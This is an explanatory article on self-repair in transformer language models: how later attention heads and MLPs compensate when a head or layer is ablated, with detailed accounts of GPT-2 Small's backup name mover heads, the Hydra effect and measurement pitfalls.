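# Self-repair in transformers: why other attention heads compensate when one is ablated

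## Ablation and how compensation for it is measured

When researchers disable one component of a transformer language model while it processes a text, later components often change their own output, and the prediction suffers less than the disabled component's contribution would suggest. This effect is called self-repair. The disabled component is usually an attention head, a small unit that carries information from one word of the text to another. Researchers first saw the effect in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and called it backup behaviour. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named it after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. That paper also uses the term "self-repair", as does *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), the broadest early survey of the effect. Although the term suggests a purpose, researchers measure self-repair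 as a difference between two numbers, which does not imply any purpose.

Self-repair matters first of all because it can make ablation results misleading. Researchers often study how a model reaches its answers by removing a part and seeing what breaks. If other parts compensate, researchers will underestimate how much the removed part contributes.

### What a transformer computes

A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. It first turns each input token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

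*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the picture of a transformer's computation that most work on self-repair relies on. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. A head or MLP reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Because components add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a contribution stays there unless a later component adds its negative. The final stream at each position is the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added there. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes out this sum layer by layer.

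An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position. Comparing the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones gives weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and the values and output matrix determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, so after an ablation a later head can either attend to a different token or attend to the same token and write something different.

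In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head that attends from the last word back to "Mary" can copy the name forward and so raise its score as the next token. An MLP works on one position at a time, so it can't copy information from earlier words. It expands the vector at that position into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to the residual stream.

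After the last layer a normalization step (LayerNorm, or its simpler variant RMSNorm) rescales the stream to a standard size. The model then compares the stream with one direction for each vocabulary token. The resulting scores are the logits, which a final function turns into probabilities. If one leaves out constant terms and folds the fixed parts of the normalization into the token directions, the logit of a token *t* is

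logit(*t*) = (*c*₁ · *w* + *c*₂ · *w* + … + *c*ₙ · *w*) / *S*

Here each *c* is what one component wrote at the final position, *w* is the direction for token *t*, and *S* is the scale factor of the final normalization. As long as *S* stays fixed, the logit is a sum of separate contributions, one from each component. But *S* depends on the size of the whole residual stream, so an ablation can change it, and that change alone produces some of the measured compensation.

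### Three ways to remove a head

Ablating a head means replacing its output during a run. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so something must take its place. Researchers mostly use one of three replacements.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces its use on attention heads to a 2019 test by Michel and colleagues, who removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most removals made little difference. Zeroing removes both the part of a head's output that varies with the text and the part that is much the same on every input. Removing the constant part can do damage unrelated to the text at hand, because training fitted the later weights to a residual stream that contains it.

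Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many inputs. This keeps the constant part of the output and, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, removes only the variation around it. A head that copies names would then contribute the average of its outputs for all the names in the dataset.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output that the same head produced on a different text. McGrath and colleagues think it is probably the most principled of the three methods, because the head really does produce the replacement vector. The results are noisy, however, because each replacement also reflects the content of the other text. They therefore used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and averaged the effects. Mean ablation instead averages the outputs first and then runs the model once, which can give a different result because the network is nonlinear.

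*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of harm from ablation. Deletion is the harm from losing the information the component computed about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself, which can make later layers treat the text as a different text or put them in a state that never arose in training. To isolate deletion, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, for the median component, the loss under this constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. None of the four replacements carries any information about the input, so the extra loss under the other three must come from spoofing. Much of the effect measured in an ablation study is therefore caused by the replacement,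 and any measurement of self-repair has the same problem.

The type of ablation matters more when more of the model is replaced. *Through the Looking Glass* first replaced only the components its method had identified as necessary for a prediction, and the result varied by seven percentage points across the three kinds of ablation. It then kept those components and replaced everything else, and the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation, 5% with mean ablation and 3% with resample ablation.

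In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put all three methods on one scale. They pair prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true or false, and record a component's value on each. On their scale, +1 is the component's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite prompt and 0 is the midpoint. Any replacement value has a position on this scale. For the three standard methods, the data determine that position, and it varies from prompt to prompt. An experimenter who zeroes a component therefore does not choose how much of the signal to remove, and may even reverse it.

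### Direct effect and total effect

The direct effect of a head is what its own output adds to a logit, which is its term in the equation above with *S* held at its value in the intact run. McGrath and colleagues define the change in this effect causally, as how far the logit moves when the head's output is swapped for the replacement and every other component is held at its intact value. Only what a component writes at the final position can have a direct effect, since anything written elsewhere has to travel through a later attention head to reach the prediction.

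To find the total effect, one swaps the head's output in the same way but lets everything after the head recompute. An ablation experiment measures this effect at the model's output.

Both measurements must remove any shift common to all logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. McGrath and colleagues, like Rushing and Nanda, subtract the average logit first. Others use the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", which cancels a common shift.

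In a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a head removes its own contribution and should also shrink the contributions of later components that took its output as input.

If ablating a head lowers a token's logit by less than the head's direct contribution, something else has compensated. The logit is a sum of terms divided by a scale factor, so if one term drops by 0.5 and the total drops by only 0.2, changes in the other terms or the scale factor have made up the remaining 0.3. Expecting a larger drop assumes that later components use the head's output to support the same token. A component that instead uses it to lower that token's logit will lower it less once the output is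 gone.

### Self-repair as a number

Rushing and Nanda turn the gap into a formula:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct next token. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, which will seldom raise this token's logit, so the direct effect falls to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, meaning that changes later in the model have made up three fifths of the loss. The formula uses the change in the direct effect because the replacement output can have a direct effect of its own. If that effect were 0.1, the head would have lost only 0.4, and self-repair would be 0.2.

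Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, use the same accounting but write losses as positive numbers. The deficit is the contribution removed, the harm is the loss that remains at the output, and repair is the deficit minus the harm. They also plot a no-response baseline, which is the score the model would have if later components did not react to the ablation. In GPT-2 XL, they zeroed increasing numbers of the heads that retrieve the right name. At the largest numbers shown, the baseline fell below zero, meaning that the model would on average have preferred the wrong name if later components had not reacted, but the real model still preferred the right one.

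The sign of a self-repair value means little without the sign of the head's original direct effect. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the correct token's logit by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3. Later components have done worse without the head's output, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage and do not count as repair. If a head had instead been lowering the correct token's logit by 0.5, removing it should raise the logit by 0.5. When the logit rises by only 0.2, self-repair is again −0.3, but here the later changes have partly offset the effect of the ablation, which is compensation in the downward direction.

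Repair can also exceed the loss. Gupta and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the point where ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, found by interpolating between ablations of different extent. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the later changes restored about 0.55 logits, so the margin for the right name ended slightly above its intact value. In the 12-billion-parameter model of the same family, the margin still fell by about 0.38. Rushing and Nanda also saw overcorrection on individual tokens, where the repair sometimes far exceeded the head's original effect.

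Repair percentages can be enormous on tokens where a head's direct effect is close to zero, because the calculation divides by that effect. Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore looked at the 2% of tokens on which a head's direct effect was largest, and for some summaries cut the percentages off at 0 and 100. Gupta and colleagues divide the average repair by the average deficit. Percentages from different papers are not directly comparable because they are calculated differently and may also come from different kinds of ablation.

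Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the measure also misses some self-repair. Some heads matter mainly because later heads use their output, so they have little direct effect to lose. When one is ablated, the formula counts the whole drop in the logit as breakage, even if other components have partly replaced what it supplied. Ahmad and colleagues add that reading a component's output directly as logits becomes less reliable the further the component is from the end of the model. They think this is why every compensating component found by earlier work is in a late layer. Their own method alters a second component in the already ablated model and records the effect on the final answer.

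### Fixed weights and a single pass

Researchers run the trained model on the same text twice, once intact and once with the head's output replaced, and compare the two runs. The weights are identical in both, so no learning is involved, and the second run retains nothing from the first. Computation within a run only goes forward, so components before the ablated head produce the same outputs in both runs, and the final logit can't affect the layers that produced it. All the compensation therefore happens within one forward pass, as the same weights process a different residual stream.

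The capacity to compensate must therefore already be in the weights before the ablation, but researchers disagree about what kind of capacity it is. McGrath and colleagues wrote of "actively self-repairing computations", in which a later layer seems to take over the function of the lost one. Ahmad and colleagues hold that the later components oppose the earlier signal in proportion to its strength, both in the intact model and after an ablation, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. The question is whether the model regulates its output as a body regulates its temperature, by corrections that depend on how far the output has strayed from some reference value, or whether something simpler looks like regulation when a researcher removes a head.

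## Backup heads in the indirect-object-identification circuit

Researchers first found self-repair while studying how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification, or IOI. The sentence names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the correct next word is the recipient's name, here "Mary". Later studies of self-repair often use this task because researchers know which heads compensate and partly understand how.

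### The task and the circuit

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Across 100,000 sentences, the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers number both from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Of the 144 heads, Wang and colleagues identified 26 that are mainly responsible for the model's performance on this task. Such a subset of components, with the connections between them, is called a circuit. This circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the remaining name.

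The model detects the repetition at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads get the same information indirectly. Previous token heads have already recorded the previous word at each position, so an induction head at the second "John" can find the word that followed the first one.

Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then carry this information to the last word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. What they write there enters the queries of later heads and lowers those heads' attention to "John". Wang and colleagues found two signals in their output, one for which name to avoid and one for where that name first stood. To separate them, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from altered sentences. A simple sum approximated the resulting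 logit differences, with an average error of 7% of the normal value:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0. When both signals were reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

Three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, perform the last step. From the final position, they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the representations of many names through each head's value and output weights. The original name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

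Wang and colleagues used a method they call path patching to find the heads that write the answer. It replaces a head's output with the same head's output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes through the model. Here the replacement could affect the logits directly or through MLPs, while all other attention heads kept their original outputs. The measured effect is therefore slightly broader than the direct effect defined earlier, which also holds the MLPs fixed.

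### Knocking out the name movers

Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies, so Wang and colleagues wanted to check whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out all three known name movers at once using mean ablation, which replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names.

After ablation, the heads that had contributed most to the right answer no longer carried any information about it, yet the logit difference fell by only about 5%.

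When Wang and colleagues ran path patching again on the ablated model, heads that had raised the logit difference only slightly before the knockout were now the main direct contributors. The negative heads lowered it less, and one of them, head 10.7, now raised it. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the knockout. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

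Wang and colleagues named eight of the newly important heads backup name movers. They included every head that did not already belong to another group and whose effect after the knockout exceeded 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

### What the eight heads do in the intact model

Only four of the eight backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble name movers before the knockout, both in where they attend and in what they write. Two others, 10.2 and 11.9, attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both names. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mostly copies that name, which on its own would favour the wrong answer. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". The paper's main text describes it as copying that name, but the appendix describes it as writing negatively. Wang and colleagues say they did not study this variety of behaviour thoroughly.

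A head can respond to the knockout only if it is in a later layer than at least one of the ablated name movers. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so a head in layer 9 receives nothing from 9.6 or 9.9, and nothing from 10.0 one layer later. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 must therefore write exactly the same vectors with and without the name movers, and any change in their measured effect has to come from later MLPs or the final normalization. They are on the list because Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their effect after the knockout, not by how much that effect had grown. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0, and only 11.2 and 11.9 come after all three name movers.

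Wang and colleagues also ran the circuit with all other heads mean-ablated and removed the circuit's heads one after another, which showed how much the backups matter. The table shows one such sequence.

| Head removed | Its behaviour in the intact model | Logit difference after removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 2.62 |
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.26 |
| 10.0 | name mover | 1.91 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 2.11 |
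| 10.10 | resembles a name mover | 1.88 |
| 10.6 | resembles a name mover | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | copies both names | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | resembles a name mover | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | mostly copies "John" | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | attends to the second "John" | 0.81 |

The starting logit difference of 2.62 is lower than the 3.10 implied by the paper's main result for the circuit, so the changes at each step are more informative than the absolute values. Removing the third name mover, 9.6, raised the logit difference by 0.20. Since 9.6 writes in favour of "Mary", the later heads' response to losing it must have outweighed its own contribution. Removing six of the backups then cut the remaining logit difference by well over half. The largest drop among the six came from removing 11.2, which mostly copies "John" when the name movers are working. Wang and colleagues used a different starting set for 9.0 and 11.9, and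 removing either head changed the score by only 0.04.

The name "backup" describes only what these heads do on this task. On repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the backup heads and name movers raise the logit of the correct next token. Wang and colleagues infer that the backups take part in predicting from context more generally. They also doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, and think parts are more likely to seem redundant when researchers study only a narrow range of a model's behavior.

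### Testing whether a circuit is complete

The backup heads exposed a weakness in the usual test of a circuit. Researchers would mean-ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the circuit still did the task. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small, where *F* is the average logit difference, *M* is the full model and *C* is the circuit. For their 26-head circuit, this gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone reached 87% of the model's score.

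To show why this is not enough, they imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, that run in parallel and feed an OR operation, so the model answers correctly if either one works. *C*₁ alone does the task perfectly, so it passes the test of faithfulness, although it is only half of what the model uses. Removing *C*₁ from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because nothing is left of the circuit while the model still answers correctly using *C*₂.

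They therefore added a criterion of completeness. For every subset *K* of the circuit's heads, the following gap should be small:

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

A complete circuit must match the model both when the two are intact and when the same components are ablated in each. If the model compensates for an ablation, the circuit must include the components that compensate.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes such as all the name movers, produced only small gaps. The third method was a greedy search that built each set one head at a time, drawing a handful of heads at random at each step and adding the one that most increased the gap. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets mixed heads from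 different classes. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and Wang and colleagues could not say what such combinations had in common.

They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, so by faithfulness alone it was the better account. But when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the full model did much better than the simple circuit, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. Under the greedy search, the simple circuit and the larger one failed about equally badly. The eight backups thus explain much of what happens when all the name movers are removed, but they don't explain some of the differences between model and circuit that appear under other removals. They don't fully explain the name-mover knockout either. Gong and colleagues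 compared how much it reduced the performance of the full model and of the circuit, and the two reductions differed by 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and by 0.30 for one with them.

### How the name movers hold the backups back

Wang and colleagues did not establish why or how the backup heads compensate, though they suspected that dropout, which randomly disables units during training, had made the model robust to missing parts. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained much of the mechanism. In the intact model, the name movers' output lowers the backup heads' attention to "Mary".

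The link runs through the query. By the time a backup head forms its query at the final position, the residual stream there contains what the name movers have written. Leaving aside normalization and constant terms, the head's attention score for "Mary" is a sum with one term for each earlier component:

score("Mary") = *c*₁ · *Wm* + *c*₂ · *Wm* + …

Each *c* is again what one component wrote at the final position, *m* is the residual stream at "Mary", and *W* is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Because attention weights sum to one, only the differences between scores matter. When a name mover has copied "Mary", its term lowers the backup's score for "Mary" relative to other names. Ablating the name mover removes that term, so the backup attends more to "Mary". Since the backup copies what it attends to, it then writes more of "Mary" into the residual stream.

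S-inhibition heads also influence the name movers through the name movers' queries. In *Talking Heads* (2024), the main example of this kind of control is inhibition heads blocking a mover head's attention to certain tokens, which prevents it from copying them. In the intact IOI circuit, S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", and the name movers reduce the backups' attention to "Mary".

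McDougall and colleagues tested the link in the weights, without ablating anything. They took the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. For each pair, they calculated how strongly a later head would attend to one name if a name mover had just copied the other. They then ranked the head's attention to the copied name itself among the 141 possibilities, from 1 for the most attention to 141 for the least, and took the median rank. The negative heads attended more to the copied name than to other names, and the backup heads attended less. The backup heads' lower attention to copied names is therefore built into the weights and occurs whenever the name movers copy a name, whether or not anyone ablates a head.

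This might also explain some of the backup heads' odd behaviour before the knockout. If a head copies names in general, but the name movers have lowered its attention to "Mary", it would be left attending to "John". Heads 10.2, 11.2 and 11.9 behave somewhat like this in the intact model.

The backups account for only part of the self-repair. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution before and after ablation and found that 39% of the total increase came from the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers are ablated.

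### The signal in the query

A simple guess is that the backup heads respond to the prediction itself. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary" by writing along the direction that the model uses to score "Mary" as the next token. If a backup head's query were sensitive to that direction, the head would attend less to "Mary" as the prediction of "Mary" strengthened, and more as it weakened.

To find the signal that controls the backup heads, McDougall and colleagues changed only the input to the later heads' queries. They split the change produced by ablating the name movers and head 10.7 into the part along the direction for "Mary" and the part perpendicular to it. They also fixed the normalization at its original scale so that rescaling could not affect the result. Removing the part along the "Mary" direction made little difference to most backup heads, so the signal controlling them lies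 mainly in the perpendicular part.

In a second experiment, the researchers added the output of name mover 9.9 to the query input in varying amounts. The negative heads attended more to "Mary" as the amount grew, even when the researchers added only the part along the "Mary" direction. One would expect the backup heads' attention to fall as the amount grew, but adding that part alone did not produce this decline.

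The two sets of results are consistent if the name movers write the identity of the copied name in more than one form. The test on the weights shows that the backups' restraint depends on which name the name movers copied. The query experiments show that most backups respond to something the name movers write other than the direction that raises the name's logit. This other signal normally accompanies a strong prediction of "Mary". The result counts against the idea that the backups track the model's confidence in the answer, although the signal could serve as a rough substitute for that confidence.

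No one appears to have identified this signal since. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in the published version of *Copy Suppression*, still left it to future work. Newer methods can isolate small signals that pass between heads, but researchers have mostly used them to trace backwards from later heads to earlier ones. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split each head's query-key matrix into 64 pairs of directions and found that usually 20 or fewer account for where the head attends. They traced the IOI circuit backwards from the three name movers, so they did not cover what the name movers pass forward to the backups. They confirmed that the circuit contains redundant paths, but noted that their method does not directly assess adaptive computations.

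*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a refined method that narrows most signals down to a single direction. The method defines a signal as something that causes attention, so removing it stops the head from attending to the token. Removing the signal that suppresses the backup heads has the opposite effect and makes them attend more. Finding that signal would require searching for what prevents attention.

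It is also uncertain how far the details apply beyond GPT-2 Small. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit's main steps in GPT-2 Medium, from detecting the repeated name to the mover heads. In another small GPT-2 model, trained at Stanford, McDougall and colleagues found a head that wrote less strongly against the right name after the ablation. Unlike GPT-2 Small's negative heads, it had attended equally to both names before the ablation. After also studying the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, they concluded that the mechanism behind the IOI task does not generalize to larger models.

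## The Hydra effect and self-repair on ordinary text

The indirect-object task uses a handful of sentence templates, and most of the work on its backup heads concerns one small model. Two later studies examined how far the effect extends. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues tested a model more than fifty times the size of GPT-2 Small on factual statements. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda tested several model families on the kind of text language models are trained on.

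### Ablating whole layers on factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues took their prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of simple facts. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and the model has to complete it, here with "baseball". They ran 1,209 of these prompts through a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token for each prompt.

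*The Hydra Effect* used resample ablation on one whole attention layer at a time, so every head in the layer lost its original output at once. To find where any compensation came from, it first recorded the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer in the intact model. It then ablated one layer, let the rest of the model recompute, and recorded all the direct effects again. Ablating a layer cannot change earlier layers, so any difference outside the ablated layer is a response by a later one.

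In McGrath and colleagues' first examples, one attention layer responded strongly and the others hardly at all. For instance, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the top token's logit much more than before. Many later MLP layers had been lowering that logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues call the later attention layer's increased contribution the "Hydra effect" and the MLPs' partial cancelling of earlier output "erasure". They acknowledge in a footnote that the comparison with the myth is loose, because sometimes only one head grows in importance and the model is still worse off on average after the ablation.

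DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause of self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused it in GPT-2 Small.

A few examples could be misleading, so McGrath and colleagues then ablated every layer on every prompt. They summarized the response to each ablation in one number:

compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

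The sum includes attention layers and MLP layers. When the ablated layer is an attention layer, the sum also includes the MLP that follows it in the same transformer block.

For each ablated layer, they fitted a straight line across the prompts, relating the layer's direct effect to the compensation that followed its removal. The share of variance explained measures how predictable the compensation is, and the slope measures how large it is relative to the direct effect. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of every loss, the line would explain all of the variance even though the repair was small.

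The fit was poor for early layers, which influence the prediction through later layers and have almost no direct effect on it. It was also poor for the last few layers, which have few layers after them that could compensate. The fit was good for the layers in between and best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below one for every layer after layer 13, so the compensation was incomplete. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

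The source of the compensation also depended on which layer was ablated. When it was an early layer, changes in later attention layers made up much more of the response. By layer 22 the MLPs' response was the better predictor of compensation, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLPs erasing less. The 92% figure is therefore little evidence that attention heads take over from one another. It mostly reflects MLPs cancelling less because there was less to cancel. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this distinction with two toy functions.

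Because McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers, they could not tell which heads in layer 20 responded, or what they responded to. They also could not tell whether layer 20 only compensated for the lost logit or also supplied information that the ablated layer would have passed to other components. They did not know how common the effect was outside factual prompts.

### Ablating single heads on ordinary text

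To study the last of these questions, Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time on text from The Pile, the public dataset on which the Pythia models were trained. They used a million tokens for Pythia, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, and fewer for other models, such as Llama-7B. They measured the logit of the token that came next in the text, whether or not the model had ranked it first.

Rushing and Nanda found that ablating a head in Pythia-1B often lowered this logit by less than the head's direct effect, even when averaged over all the text. Some of these heads were in the last layer. Attention heads and the MLP in each layer of this model run in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after a last-layer head, and only the final normalization can compensate for its ablation.

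Rushing and Nanda then repeated the measurement on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on these tokens, in models of different sizes and families. Researchers studying a head's function are usually most interested in these tokens, but the result does not estimate self-repair on a typical token.

The repair was partial, and its size followed no simple rule, varying widely among heads in the same layer. Rushing and Nanda note that their data falsify, for example, the hypothesis that all late heads are repaired by 70%. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues found at middle layers is best read as an average for whole layers on one kind of prompt.

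Self-repair varied even more between individual tokens. Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted each one's direct effect against the change in the logit when the head was ablated, using 5,000 tokens. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed self-repair on average, but the amount ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's whole contribution on others. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, direct effect and logit change had no clear relation. This is more surprising for 20.14, which had substantial direct effects. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may compensate for it almost completely.

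McGrath and colleagues had found a weak relation between direct and total effects when they ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda thought that removing a whole layer might be too drastic, so they expected cleaner results from removing a single head. The results were just as messy, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanistic explanation.

Some of the scatter may come from the ablation, though. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacements to reduce this noise, whereas Rushing and Nanda describe drawing replacements from one other set of texts, so their plots of single tokens probably contain some of it. Ahmad and colleagues reject the conclusion itself. They hold that later components respond in fixed proportion to the signal. If so, a standard ablation could make the response look erratic, because it removes a different amount of signal on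 each prompt. However, their evidence comes from matched true and false statements, and no one seems to have repeated the test on ordinary text.

### Replications in other models

*Through the Looking Glass* found a similar shortfall with much smaller components: single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. The model had the GPT-2 Small architecture and was trained on ordinary web text. Removing the components that contributed most to a prediction should have lowered the predicted token's logit by the sum of their contributions. The actual drop was 42% of that sum for the top 4 components, 50% for the top 16 and 47% for the top 64. The paper attributes the missing part of the drop to self-repair.

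Such ratios can also mislead, according to the paper, because removing components shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalization then scales up every logit. In the released version of GPT-2, this inflation was so strong that the ratio of actual to predicted loss was negative. The paper's preferred measure is therefore the gap between the predicted token and its strongest rival. In the model behind the 42–50% figures, the two measures rarely differed in the direction of the effect.

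Compensation between layers also appears in OLMo-1B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, ablated one layer at a time and measured how the next layer responded. Compensation occurred in the deeper layers early in training and was concentrated in the middle layers by the end. A model they trained on artificial sequences, in which each token depended only on the few before it, did not develop the effect. Because they measured only the next layer, they would have missed a response like the one in Chinchilla, where layer 20 responds to the ablation of layer 18.

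Fine-tuning can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied Rushing and Nanda's measure to name mover 9.9 as a model was fine-tuned on the indirect-object task. Self-repair grew steadily with training until its behaviour changed abruptly.

A related pattern exists in many current models even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of varied text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to point partly against the output of the layer before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it could even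 make the next layer's output point in the direction of the missing output, and this effect was strongest in the earlier layers.

This looks like the erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in MLPs, and Patrawala and colleagues also found that MLPs did most of the opposing. But it can't account for all the self-repair on ordinary text, because GPT-2 lacks the pattern and still shows self-repair. The pattern is also clearest in the first two thirds of a model's layers, whereas Rushing and Nanda found self-repair mainly in the later ones. The two studies also measured different things, since a layer can oppose the previous layer's output without changing the next token's logit.

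It is less clear whether compensation weakens as models grow. On the indirect-object task, Gupta and colleagues found that larger Pythia models restored a smaller share of the loss, and OPT models showed a similar trend. But in Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model, it took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response to an ablation, compared with one head in Pythia-1B. Excluding the negative heads, the net change in the remaining heads' direct effects was only 0.07 logits, yet the model lost a further 0.30 logits when the researchers stopped the main responding heads from changing. They suggest that heads changing in opposite directions may partly cancel in the net figure.

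### How compensation distorts estimates of importance

Researchers can measure a head's importance by its direct effect or its total effect, and self-repair makes the two differ. The indirect-object experiments by Gupta and colleagues show how large the difference can be. They ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each model. They then repeated the ablation while holding the main backup heads and two negative heads at their outputs from the intact model. The table gives the loss in logit difference, so a negative number means the model did better after the ablation.

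| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Loss when later heads can respond | Loss when backup and negative heads are held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the retrieval heads contribute about 0.8 logits to the right answer, but an ordinary ablation would make them look useless or slightly harmful. Holding the responding heads fixed during the ablation reveals most of that contribution. The resulting logit drop doesn't exactly match the direct contribution, because the held heads would also have changed what later components did. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the drop is twice the direct contribution.

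The direct effect isn't a safe substitute, because it overstates how much of a head's work reaches the prediction if later MLPs reliably erase part of what the head writes. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a head has one "true effect" when its direct effect is high and later components fully make up for its loss. One could call such a head irrelevant, or important but compensated for. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that acts in the intact model or with the components that compensate once it is gone, and suggest that formal theories of causation might help answer this.

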